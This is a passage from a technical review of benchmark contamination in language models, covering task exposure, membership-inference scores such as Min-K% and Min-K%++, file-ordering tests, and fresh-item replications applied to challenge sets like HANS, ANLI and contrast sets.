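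Li and Flanigan also searched the instruction data of Vicuna, a tuned version of Meta's LLaMA model, for examples of each task. They found 33 for RTE, 33 for WNLI and 28 for QNLI, and Vicuna scored between 7.7 and 10.6 points higher than the original LLaMA on these three datasets. On the eight datasets for which the search found no examples, Vicuna scored about 6 points lower on average. This pattern is consistent with Vicuna benefiting from task examples in its training data, but the changes on those eight datasets ranged from −23.2 to +10.3 points, so a gain of 10 points on any one dataset could have another cause.

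When a model's training data was secret, Li and Flanigan prompted the model to write training examples. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which has the same stated cut-off as code-davinci-002, produced examples for four inference tasks. Its successor, text-davinci-003, also produced examples for BoolQ and for MRPC, the paraphrase dataset on which it looked robust in Chen and colleagues' tests. But Li and Flanigan counted any suitable example, even if it matched nothing in the dataset, and a model might be able to write one after training on a paper that describes the task.

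The best-controlled evidence comes from other benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They fitted the equation

A = α max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε,

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, cₑ is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above chance (r), and ε is random error. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power.

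| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' advantage as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same after fine-tuning every model on the same task data | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advantage of older models given task data over the same models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same after fine-tuning both groups on the task data | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models' advantage disappeared once all the models had trained on the same labelled examples. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that fine-tuning older models on the examples gave them an advantage of about the same size over the same models without that training. They conclude that the newer models were ahead mainly because they had already been trained for the tasks.

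Leaked test items are a less likely explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no significant lead when the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers, but they had a large lead when the prompt listed the answers as options, as MMLU does. The questions were the same both times, so the newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice tests.

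The same could happen with a challenge set. Smith and colleagues' 530-billion-parameter model scored near chance on HANS with no examples in the prompt, partly because it strongly favoured one answer and often gave higher probability to words that weren't among the options. Training on other true-or-false tasks might correct both faults and raise its HANS score without making it less reliant on word overlap.

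Even a small amount of task data can have a large effect. The OLMo 2 developers continued training a pretrained model on 576 million more tokens, about a third of them mathematics, including GSM8K's training split and synthetic problems modelled on it. Accuracy on 200 GSM8K test questions rose from 28.5% to 63.5%.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a newer method that tries to equalise exposure without a labelled training set. After a single training example, it trains each model by reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions. This made the ranking of models on two mathematics benchmarks much more consistent. For a challenge set, however, the method would train every model on the test inputs, which could teach them the pattern the set was meant to test.

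### Is task exposure a flaw?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task "is not a malpractice", unlike training on test data. Fine-tuned models also learn tasks from labelled examples, and nobody objects to that. Someone who wants a model to label sentence pairs has no reason to prefer one that learned to do so without examples. If the test items did not leak into the training data, a high ANLI score from a model trained on Flan 2022 fairly measures how well it handles ANLI-style items.

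Earlier training on labelled examples of the same tasks would make it harder to explain why a prompted model does well. Si and colleagues expected prompting to be more robust because it leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. If those weights already reflect thousands of labelled examples, the comparison is between two models trained on different labelled data, and prompting may have little to do with the result. FLAN and T0 are better evidence on how prompted models generalise, because their developers held out whole types of task from training.

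Task exposure reduces the value of a challenge set more than that of an ordinary test set, even as a measure of performance. Researchers use HANS because a model that fails on its few sentence patterns probably relies on word overlap in other sentences too. A model trained on those patterns can get them right and still rely on word overlap in sentences that HANS doesn't cover.

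## Can membership inference show that a model saw a challenge set?

Outsiders can't search the training data of code-davinci-002 or most other commercial models, so they have to look for signs of contamination in the models themselves. Membership inference uses a model's outputs or probabilities to judge whether a given text was in its training data. Training raises the probability a model gives to the text it learns from, so a text from the training data should have a higher probability than a comparable text that wasn't in it.

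The hard part is finding a comparable text, because models also give high probability to unseen text that uses common phrases, repeats itself or resembles other training text. HANS reuses a few sentence patterns thousands of times, ANLI quotes Wikipedia, and contrast sets repeat older test items almost word for word.

Most of the methods also need the probability of every token in a text that the tester supplies, which many commercial services don't report. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis got answer probabilities from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro but none from Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7, and they ran their membership tests only on models with public weights. Nobody can test a model its developer has withdrawn unless a copy survives elsewhere.

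### Scoring one text at a time

The simplest score is the average log probability of a text's tokens. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the least probable tokens. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, while a seen text contains fewer. Their score, Min-K%, is

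Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum covers the k% of tokens with the lowest probability and E is the number of those tokens. They set k to 20, so the score for a 100-token passage is the average over its 20 least probable tokens. The tester counts the text as seen if the score is above some threshold.

Min-K% tends to flag unseen text made of common words, as *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out. That is a serious weakness for HANS, whose sentences are about doctors, actors and judges. Zhang, Sun, Yeats and colleagues (2024), in *Min-K%++*, corrected for how predictable each position in the text is. For each token they computed

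zₜ = (log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − μₜ) / σₜ,

then averaged the lowest k% of these values. Here μₜ is the average log probability of the next token when it is drawn from the model's own predictions, and σₜ is the standard deviation. After "The doctor paid the", many nouns are possible and each has a low probability, so μₜ is low too and "actor" does not count as a surprise. The correction requires the probabilities of every word in the model's vocabulary, which *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* notes are unavailable for closed models like GPT-3.

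Researchers usually report a detector's performance as its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen seen text higher than a randomly chosen unseen text. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect separation. Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on their WikiMIA benchmark, where it averaged 72% across five models, compared with 67% for average log probability. According to the abstract of the 2025 conference version, Min-K%++ beat the next-best method on WikiMIA by 6.2 to 10.5 points.

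These results probably overstate what the methods can do, because the seen and unseen texts in WikiMIA differ in age. The seen texts are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and the unseen ones are event pages created after the start of 2023. A model trained before 2023 will give low probability to the names and facts of later events whether or not the detector can recognise training text. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) say in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that the apparent successes of these attacks on large language models usually result from a flaw of this general kind.

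Detection is much worse when the seen and unseen texts come from the same source. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) introduced MIMIR, a test collection built from the Pile, the public corpus used to train the Pythia models. Most of the five attacks it tested were close to random guessing on most kinds of text. On the same collection, Zhang, Sun, Yeats and colleagues report AUCs of 52.6% to 55.9% for Min-K% and 52.4% to 58.7% for Min-K%++, depending on model size. Even with an AUC of 58.7%, a detector would rank a seen and an unseen text in the wrong order about 41% of the time.

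Membership inference is difficult partly because "unseen" texts often resemble text the model was trained on. In the MIMIR experiments, more than 30% of the seven-word runs in the average unseen Wikipedia or ArXiv text also occurred in the training data. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) similarly suggests that Min-K%++ may become less effective in large training runs because the seen and unseen texts are too alike.

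More computing power makes membership inference more accurate, but not accurate enough to show that a model saw a challenge set. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on models with up to 1 billion parameters. The attack requires training many reference models to learn how much a text's presence in the training data changes the probability a model assigns to it. It did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 70% in practical settings. Nobody outside OpenAI could train such reference models for code-davinci-002, because that would take the undisclosed training data and a very large budget.

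The newest comparison, *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), also reports weak results. Min-K% averaged between 56 and 62 across five models, depending on text length, and Min-K%++ between 56 and 60. These figures are apparently AUCs in per cent. Paraphrasing the texts lowered both methods to between 53 and 58.

Shi and colleagues had far better results when they planted benchmark items themselves. They continued training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 27 million tokens that included 200 items each from BoolQ, IMDB and two other datasets, and held out another 200 from each. Min-K% could not rely on differences in date or style here, but it still reached an AUC of 91% on BoolQ and 98% on IMDB. With a learning rate ten times lower, the AUCs fell to 64% and 76%.

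BoolQ and IMDB are the source datasets for two contrast sets, so this experiment is closer to our question than WikiMIA is. But Shi and colleagues tested the model right after a short burst of training, when its memory of the items was freshest. In a real pretraining run, the items would be scattered among hundreds of billions of tokens, most of which the model would see later. Shi and colleagues also found that items were easier to detect when they occurred more often. The experiment shows that Min-K% can detect benchmark items that left a strong trace in the model, but the MIMIR results suggest that ordinary pretraining text seldom leaves one.

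### Asking the model to fill in the text

Some tests need only the model's written replies. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes one by Shahriar Golchin and Mihai Surdeanu. The tester gives the model the beginning of an item, and GPT-4 judges how close the model's continuation is to the real one. A model that had seen ANLI's melee item might continue "Melee weapons are good for" with "ranged and hand-to-hand combat". That would be hard to explain as a guess, because the claim is false and the passage contradicts it. Oren and colleagues object that such tests detect only strong memorisation and do not guarantee a limit on false positives.

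Completion could be useful for contrast sets because it can help show whether a model has memorised an original item or its edited version. If the tester supplies "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression", a model that has memorised the original should continue with "once", and one that has memorised the edited version should continue with "before". A model could also reasonably guess either word, so the tester would need to use many such items and compare the results with how often models that predate the contrast set choose the edited word.

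In a related test, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one content word in the middle of each item and counted how often Qwen3.8-27B recovered it exactly. In their first version, the model recovered between 43% and 70% of the words in tasks with paired sentences. This is not clear evidence of memorisation, because the hidden word often appeared in the other sentence of the pair, where the model could copy it. When they hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%. The rate for single-sentence tasks hardly changed.

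The table gives their results for the inference datasets and each dataset's average Min-K%++ score. A score closer to zero suggests the text is more familiar to the model.

| Dataset | Words recovered, copying possible | Words recovered, copying ruled out | Min-K%++, Qwen3.8-27B | Min-K%++, OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 56.3% | 29.0% | −1.89 | −1.88 |
| RTE | 66.4% | 32.4% | −1.78 | −1.49 |
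| ANLI round 1 | 67.5% | 34.0% | −1.79 | −1.07 |
| ANLI round 2 | 69.2% | 31.3% | −1.84 | −1.03 |
| ANLI round 3 | 59.2% | 26.6% | −2.18 | −1.49 |

With copying ruled out, the model recovered words from ANLI about as often as from MNLI, which gives no reason to think it had memorised one more than the other. This doesn't rule out memorisation of either. A good language model will guess some hidden words correctly from context, and without a result for comparable unseen items, we can't tell whether 29% is high.

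OLMo 3 32B has the most striking scores in the table, −1.07 and −1.03 on the first two rounds of ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute them to familiar Wikipedia passages, which fits their finding that OLMo 2's training data contain most of those passages but very few of the long hypotheses. The passage makes up most of an ANLI item, so it probably also supplies most of the tokens that determine the item's score.

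The Wikipedia explanation seems better than task exposure. OLMo 3's late pretraining probably included ANLI's training examples through the FLAN data, but those data cover all three rounds, so we would expect task exposure to produce a high score on round 3 too. Round 3 takes far fewer passages from Wikipedia, and its score is the same as RTE's.

Qwen3.8-27B doesn't show the same pattern, although its developers presumably trained it on Wikipedia too. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis describe these indicators as noisy, and the difference between the two models' results supports that description. A more informative test would score only the hypothesis, given the passage, and compare that score with the scores of newly written hypotheses for the same passage.

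### Why HANS defeats these tests

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not test HANS, and their masked-word method would hardly work on it. HANS hypotheses are made from the words of their premises, so a rule against hiding shared words leaves almost nothing to hide. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor" have the same three content words. The tester could hide "resigned" in "The judges heard the actors resigned", but many other verbs would fit. PAWS has the same problem because its paired sentences have nearly the same words.

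Min-K% would also have very few tokens to score. A HANS pair has about 13 tokens, and 20% of that is two or three. Shi and colleagues found that detection gets harder as texts get shorter. Their best-known result on a closed model is an AUC of 88% for recognising books in the training data of text-davinci-003. That test used 512-word excerpts, and the unseen books were all newer than the seen ones.

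HANS has an advantage over the other sets because a tester can generate new pairs from its templates. These would have the same vocabulary, grammar and length as the published pairs, so they would make an almost ideal unseen group. If a model gave the published pairs higher probability on average, the likely reason would be exposure to those exact pairs. A null result would be less useful, because a model that had learned the patterns from HANS's training pairs would give both groups the same probability on average and could still have an unfair advantage on both.

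### Testing the order of the file

Oren and colleagues built a test on the fact that a copied test file preserves the order of its items as well as their wording. If the order of a dataset is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should not systematically give that order a higher probability than any other. A model trained on the file may have learned which item follows which, and will then give the published order a higher probability.

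In the basic version, the tester joins the items into one long text in their published order, gets its log probability from the model, and repeats this for m random shuffles. If b of the shuffles have a higher probability than the published order, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

With 99 shuffles, none of them more probable than the published order, p is 0.01. Smaller p-values require more shuffles, which soon becomes expensive. Oren and colleagues therefore preferred a second version, which cuts the file into r consecutive blocks and shuffles the items only within each block. For block i, the statistic is

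sᵢ = log p(block i in published order) − average log p(block i shuffled).

A t-test then checks whether the average of the sᵢ is greater than zero. The published order now only has to be somewhat more probable than the average shuffle in most blocks, rather than more probable than nearly every shuffle.

To measure how sensitive the test is, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20.2 billion tokens, to which they added ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 items. The test missed all three sets that occurred once, with p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48. It detected every set that occurred ten times or more, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for 1,000 MNLI items that occurred ten times. In a further experiment, the test detected some sets that occurred twice and became fairly reliable at about four copies.

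Oren and colleagues then tested four public models, including LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, on eight benchmarks. The p-values for BoolQ were between 0.42 and 0.90, so there is no sign that these models had seen the BoolQ file repeatedly. The only low value for a single test set was 0.001, for Mistral on the science questions in ARC. With 31 combinations of model and benchmark, the chance of at least one value that low by luck is about 3%, and Oren and colleagues advise caution about this result.

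The ordering test suits HANS better than any item-level score. Each HANS sentence is short and ordinary, but the signal comes from the order of the examples, and 30,000 pairs make many blocks to test. Familiar source text also can't produce a false positive. Training on every Wikipedia passage in ANLI would not lead a model to assign a higher probability to those passages in the order of the ANLI file.

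However, the test assumes that the published order is random. If the HANS file keeps pairs from the same template together, any competent model will assign a higher probability to that order than to a full shuffle, because each sentence helps to predict the next one of the same form. The tester could avoid this by shuffling pairs only within a template, where their order should be arbitrary. Each template has 1,000 pairs, about the size of the sets in Oren and colleagues' experiment. The same test on a model trained before HANS appeared would show whether some other regularity in the file was producing a false positive. Oren and colleagues used BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers, as their control.

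Contrast sets are harder to test by shuffling. In the BoolQ contrast set, groups of examples share a passage, and examples from the same group are more predictable when they are next to each other. The tester would therefore have to keep each group together and shuffle the groups, which leaves only 70 units to reorder. The smallest test set that Oren and colleagues detected had 544 items and appeared 100 times in the training data.

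The test can't detect training examples that developers have shuffled. Instruction tuning usually mixes examples from many datasets, so a model could have learned from all of ANLI's training split without seeing it in its original order. The test would also miss paraphrased copies and items quoted one at a time in papers.

### Adding examples from the same dataset

A newer method tests whether a model still has anything to learn from a dataset. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) compares the probability a model gives an item on its own with the probability it gives the same item after another from the dataset. When the dataset is unfamiliar, the added example usually raises the probability because it shows the model what the text will be like. The example adds little if the model has already learned from the dataset, and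 it may disrupt the memorised sequence.

For each item x, they computed the change in average log probability per token,

Δ(x) = log p(x with another item before it) − log p(x alone).

The dataset's score is the percentage of its items for which Δ is negative. In the experiments, nearly all the training datasets scored above 80%, and nearly all the unseen ones scored below 60%. The score separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%.

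That figure applies to whole datasets, not single items, and comes from an easy comparison. The seen datasets were mostly parts of large corpora, such as Wikipedia, GitHub and ArXiv. The unseen ones included new benchmarks, recent news, a computer's system log and the transcript of a meeting. The two groups differ in kind and date as well as membership, a weakness shared with WikiMIA. A stricter comparison used problems from different years of the same mathematics competition. The median score was 5 to 15 points lower for problems that came out after a model's training data was collected, a real difference but much smaller than the gap between 60% and 80%.

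Zawalski and colleagues say that a high score doesn't prove that the test set was in the training data. When they fine-tuned a Pythia model on part of MMLU, it also scored high on MMLU questions it had not seen. A model trained on Flan 2022 could therefore score high on ANLI's test set because of ANLI's training examples, which would be task exposure rather than a leak. The method sometimes distinguishes the two. Qwen 2.5's developers deliberately trained it on GSM8K's training set and removed questions that overlapped with the test set, and the method gave it a score of 100% on the training set and 27% on the test set.

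The method could easily miss a model's exposure to HANS. Zawalski and colleagues found that a dataset made of one text repeated many times scores zero for every model, because an identical example always helps the model predict the text. HANS is far less repetitive, and a Wikipedia sample with only eight distinct texts, each repeated 16 times, still scored almost normally. But seeing one HANS pair helps a model a lot in predicting the next, so the HANS score may be too low. Zawalski and colleagues also leave out the first 10 tokens of each item to avoid effects from the join between two texts. For a typical HANS pair, that would leave about three tokens, all from the end of a hypothesis whose words are already in the premise.

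The BoolQ contrast set is large enough for the method, which gives stable scores with as few as 100 items, but it closely resembles the original dataset. Zawalski and colleagues found that training on either a benchmark or a rephrased version of it raised the score of the other. A high score for a contrast set could therefore mean that the model had seen only the original questions.

### From flagged items to the share of a set

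Puerto and colleagues argue that membership inference can work on large models, but only when the tester pools many documents. A weak detector might then estimate what share of a challenge set a model has seen, even if it can't say which items. Suppose that it flags a share t of seen items and a share f of unseen items. If it flags a share q of the whole set, the share seen is

c = (q − f) / (t − f).

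A detector might flag 15% of seen items and 10% of unseen items, which is the kind of small difference we would expect on pretraining data. If it flags 12% of a challenge set, the estimated share of the set that the model saw is (12 − 10) / (15 − 10), or 40%.

The estimated share of items seen depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which is the rate at which the test flags unseen items. If that rate is 9%, the share seen is 50%, and if it is 11%, the share is 25%. For contamination to explain code-davinci-002's small gap on HANS, the model must have seen at least 28% of the pairs. An error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate could therefore change whether contamination is a sufficient explanation. Testers have to estimate this rate from unseen items that match the challenge set in style, length and date, and such items are hard to get except for HANS.

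Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With 1,000 items, about the size of one ANLI test set, the 12% has a standard error of 1 point, which becomes about 21 points in the estimated share. The standard error of the share is about 35 points with the 339 examples of the BoolQ contrast set and about 4 points with all 30,000 HANS pairs. These figures assume that items are independent, so they understate the error for sets made of groups or templates. A large set removes most of the sampling error but does not correct a wrong false-positive rate.

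The detector would be almost useless for identifying contaminated items. If the model had seen 40% of the set, a flagged item would have a 50% chance of being contaminated, and an unflagged item a 39% chance. Removing the flagged items and scoring the model on the rest would therefore leave most of the contaminated items in the test.

### Does later training hide the signal?

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, which could weaken the traces these methods look for. Zawalski and colleagues found that base models and their instruction-tuned versions usually had very similar scores, so ordinary instruction tuning does not seem to hide the signal from their method. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B was a clear exception. It scored above 99% on every dataset, which made them all look contaminated, apparently because its training for chat and reasoning had made it bad at predicting ordinary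 text. Its confidence fell even when the example was identical to the item.

Something similar may affect Min-K%++. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that the Wikipedia passages in ANLI stood out in OLMo 3 32B but not in Qwen3.8-27B. They used a base version only for OLMo. Chat training could explain the different results, though the two models also differ in their data and design.

Further pretraining is probably a bigger problem than instruction tuning. Zawalski and colleagues tracked OLMo 7B during training and found that scores stayed roughly constant after about the first 2% of the run. But the datasets with high scores were parts of the corpus that the model kept seeing. A test file that occurred only once or twice near the beginning would not be reinforced in this way, and experiments by Bordt and colleagues suggest that its effect would mostly fade.

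Contamination may still do harm after its trace has faded, since Kocyigit and Yildirim found that a model's advantage on test items it has seen can return with further training. A membership test run before the advantage returns might find nothing.

### What positive and negative results support

A high Min-K%++ score for a challenge set is evidence that its text is familiar to the model, but it can't show whether the model saw the test items, their source passages or similar text. For ANLI, the most likely explanation is that the model saw the source passages, which BERT and RoBERTa very probably saw too. A high score on the in-context test supports a slightly stronger claim, that the model has learned from this dataset or something very similar, especially if other models score much lower on the same set.

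A positive ordering test is the strongest evidence available without the training data. If the order within the file is random and an older control model doesn't give it a higher probability than other orders, the most plausible explanation is that the tested model trained on a copy of the file. For HANS and ANLI, that copy would probably include the labels, because the published files do. It is difficult to test directly whether the model memorized the labels, since it might also give the correct label a higher probability because it can do the task.

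Negative results from item-level scores are very weak evidence that a model did not see a text, because these scores often miss texts that the model certainly saw. A negative result from the ordering test is more informative. That test becomes reasonably dependable when the training data contains about four copies of the challenge set, and four labelled copies could be enough to explain code-davinci-002's small gap on HANS. If results from small models carry over to larger ones, the test would have a fair chance of detecting enough copies to explain that gap.

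The ordering test would miss a single copy of a challenge set. One copy would usually add little to a score, but it could matter more for HANS because its patterns repeat. A negative result on HANS would therefore be evidence against repeated verbatim copies, but the model could still have learned the patterns from one copy or from a shuffled training set.

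## How do prompted models do on challenge items written after their training?

Testers who can't tell whether a model has seen a challenge set can test it on fresh items, which are written or generated after the developer collected the model's training data. The model can't have memorised these items, so if they are as hard as the public ones, a drop in accuracy from public to fresh items shows how much memorisation inflated the public score.

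Let F be accuracy on the fresh items. With the earlier symbols for public accuracy (A), the share of items seen (c), and accuracy on seen (s) and unseen (u) items,

A − F = c(s − u) + (u − F).

The term c(s − u) is the inflation, and u − F is the difference in difficulty between the two sets. A tester can measure A and F but not u, so the estimate of inflation is accurate only to the extent that the sets match in difficulty. Correcting a robustness gap also requires fresh items for the ordinary set, because memorization may have inflated scores on both the ordinary and challenge sets.

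No published study appears to have tested prompted models on HANS, ANLI or contrast-set items written after the models' training, for the sets that Si and colleagues used. Two later studies, *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) and *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), tested prompted models on the public HANS pairs. The closest evidence comes from new items in the style of MNLI and new challenge sets about negation.

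### Why equal difficulty is hard to achieve

The best-known attempt to remake a test set comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs for ImageNet, a benchmark on which researchers had been tuning their models for almost a decade. They drew photographs with similar upload dates from the same website as the originals and gave workers the same labelling instructions. Models still scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs than on the originals.

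Each extra point on the old test set went with 1.1 points on the new one. This is evidence against overfitting to the old set as the explanation, because if years of tuning had inflated the scores, gains on the old set should have gone with smaller gains on the new one.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. They measured each photograph's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the labeled object, and made three versions of the test set with different selection rules. Average accuracy on the three versions was 11.8 points lower, 3.2 points lower and 2.1 points higher than on the original set. All three versions drew on the same pool of photographs, and the researchers removed incorrect labels from each.

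The −11.8 is for the version meant to match the original's selection frequencies. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that it did not. Only about ten workers rated each photograph, so some hard photographs got a high selection frequency by luck, and the candidate pool contained more hard photographs than ImageNet did. When 40 workers rated each photograph, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this left only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

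Noisy matching therefore produced a false drop of about 8 points, nearly as large as the 8.9-point lead on the BoolQ contrast set that contamination would have to explain. The same thing could happen to anyone who drafts many new hypotheses, has two or three people rate their difficulty, and keeps those that seem to match.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) controlled difficulty more carefully when they remade a mathematics test. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, they had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modelled on GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed the quality checks, and the researchers then discarded more until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

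They also checked how well GSM1k matched GSM8K without relying on the models suspected of having seen GSM8K. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.83% of the time, where chance is 20%. Annotators solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 GSM8K problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained on data from before GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets, though models that old solve few problems from either. BERT, which predates HANS, could provide a similar check for that set.

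Models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K, and most versions of Phi and Mistral did worse on GSM1k. Scores tended to drop more for models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability. The strongest models' scores dropped very little.

A model whose score does not drop may still have seen the test. If it could have solved the items anyway, s is close to u and memory adds little to its score. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards this explanation for the strongest models. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and its developer is unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone.

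An easier method is to sort existing items by date, but this often leaves few recent ones. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a test of data science programming, compares 904 tasks from before June 2024 with 96 later ones. Pass rates were 3.5% lower on the later tasks on average. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 67.6% to 60.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 59.3% to 63.5%. With only 96 later tasks, a single model's pass rate on them has a standard error of about 5 points, so either change could be due to chance.

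### Inference with the nouns removed

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote fresh inference items to answer a related question. Fine-tuned models often label an MNLI pair correctly even after researchers delete all its nouns or shuffle its words, although people find many of the damaged pairs difficult or impossible to label. If prompted models can do this too, they may be recognising pairs from their training data or relying on cues that remain, such as the word "not", which is common in MNLI's contradictions.

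The study tested eight large models and, for comparison, fine-tuned models of the BERT and RoBERTa type. Four of the large models have public weights (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3), and the other four were used only through hosted services (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7). The items were damaged in up to 19 ways, including removing one class of words, keeping only certain classes, shuffling the words and deleting the premise. Without its nouns, ANLI's melee hypothesis would read "are good for ranged and hand-to-hand".

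To compare models that start from different scores, they calculated the share of above-chance accuracy that each one keeps,

R = 100 × (s_damaged − chance) / (s_clean − chance).

RoBERTa, for example, scored 87.8% on MNLI and 72.8% without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so it kept 39.5 of 54.5 points, or 72%.

Raw accuracy can mislead because models tend to give a single answer when the input is damaged. When nouns were removed, Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to at least 96% of the items in MNLI, RTE and round 1 of ANLI. Where a model's answer probabilities were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore subtracted each answer's average score across all items from its score on each item, then chose the highest. This correction raised DeepSeek's R on MNLI from 22% to 49%. They could not apply it to Mistral or Grok, so those models' figures may be too low.

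The table gives R for the public and the fresh items. RoBERTa's ANLI figure comes from a larger version of the model, trained on ANLI and other inference data.

| Model | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | Fresh MNLI-style, no nouns | Fresh cue-free, no nouns | Fresh MNLI-style, only nouns and verbs | Fresh cue-free, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
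| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 | not run | not run |

On the public items, every system that answers directly keeps 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok, which reasons before it answers, keeps almost as much on ANLI as on MNLI, but its results come from only 400 items per task. RoBERTa, like the systems that answer directly, keeps more on MNLI than on ANLI. Its good result on damaged MNLI comes from learning MNLI's training examples, so a prompted model could get a similar result without having seen the test items.

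Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested directly for an effect of exposure. They divided the items in MNLI and the three ANLI rounds by whether the premise occurs in OLMo 2's public training data, and compared how much accuracy the models lost on each group. Four models, four test sets and five kinds of damage gave 80 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in seven of these, compared with about four expected by chance, and the seven differences were not all in the same direction. The average difference was less than one point.

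This is good evidence that familiar premises don't help models with damaged items, but it covers only exposure to the source texts. Too few of the hypotheses appeared in the corpus to make the same comparison for them. Two of the four models, Qwen and Muse Glimmer, also come from other developers, whose training data may contain different premises.

The evidence for cues is stronger. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier to guess the label from the words of the hypothesis alone, and it was right on 54.3% of MNLI. They called the items it got right easy and the rest hard. When they removed nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy items than on the hard ones, and when they removed the whole premise, it lost 18.1 points less. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which deletes words like "not" and "never", it lost more on the easy items. Qwen and the smaller OLMo model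 showed the same reversal.

The hosted models did not show this pattern on MNLI. GPT-4o even lost 9.2 points more on the easy items when the nouns were removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge that they can't rule out memorisation of MNLI for these models.

### The 368 fresh items

For the fresh items, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia articles and daily news pages created after 1 September 2026. They dropped any sentence that shared 13 consecutive words with OLMo 2's training data. Two models that were not part of the test, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote one hypothesis for each label in each of two styles, MNLI-style and cue-free. They wrote the MNLI-style hypotheses from MNLI's original instructions, with MNLI training pairs as examples. For the cue-free hypotheses, the instructions prohibited the best-known cues to the label, such as negation in contradictions.

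Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without knowing the intended labels. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept a pair only if every label it received matched the intended one and nobody flagged a problem. That left 168 MNLI-style pairs and 148 cue-free pairs. Each of another 52 pairs combines a sentence from the first version of a new article with its current version.

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested this way kept more of their accuracy on the cue-free items. Within the MNLI-style items, removing nouns lowered accuracy by 11 to 28 points less on those the simple classifier got right than on the rest, and the difference was statistically reliable for seven of the eight models. The hosted models also showed this effect,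 although they had not shown it on MNLI.

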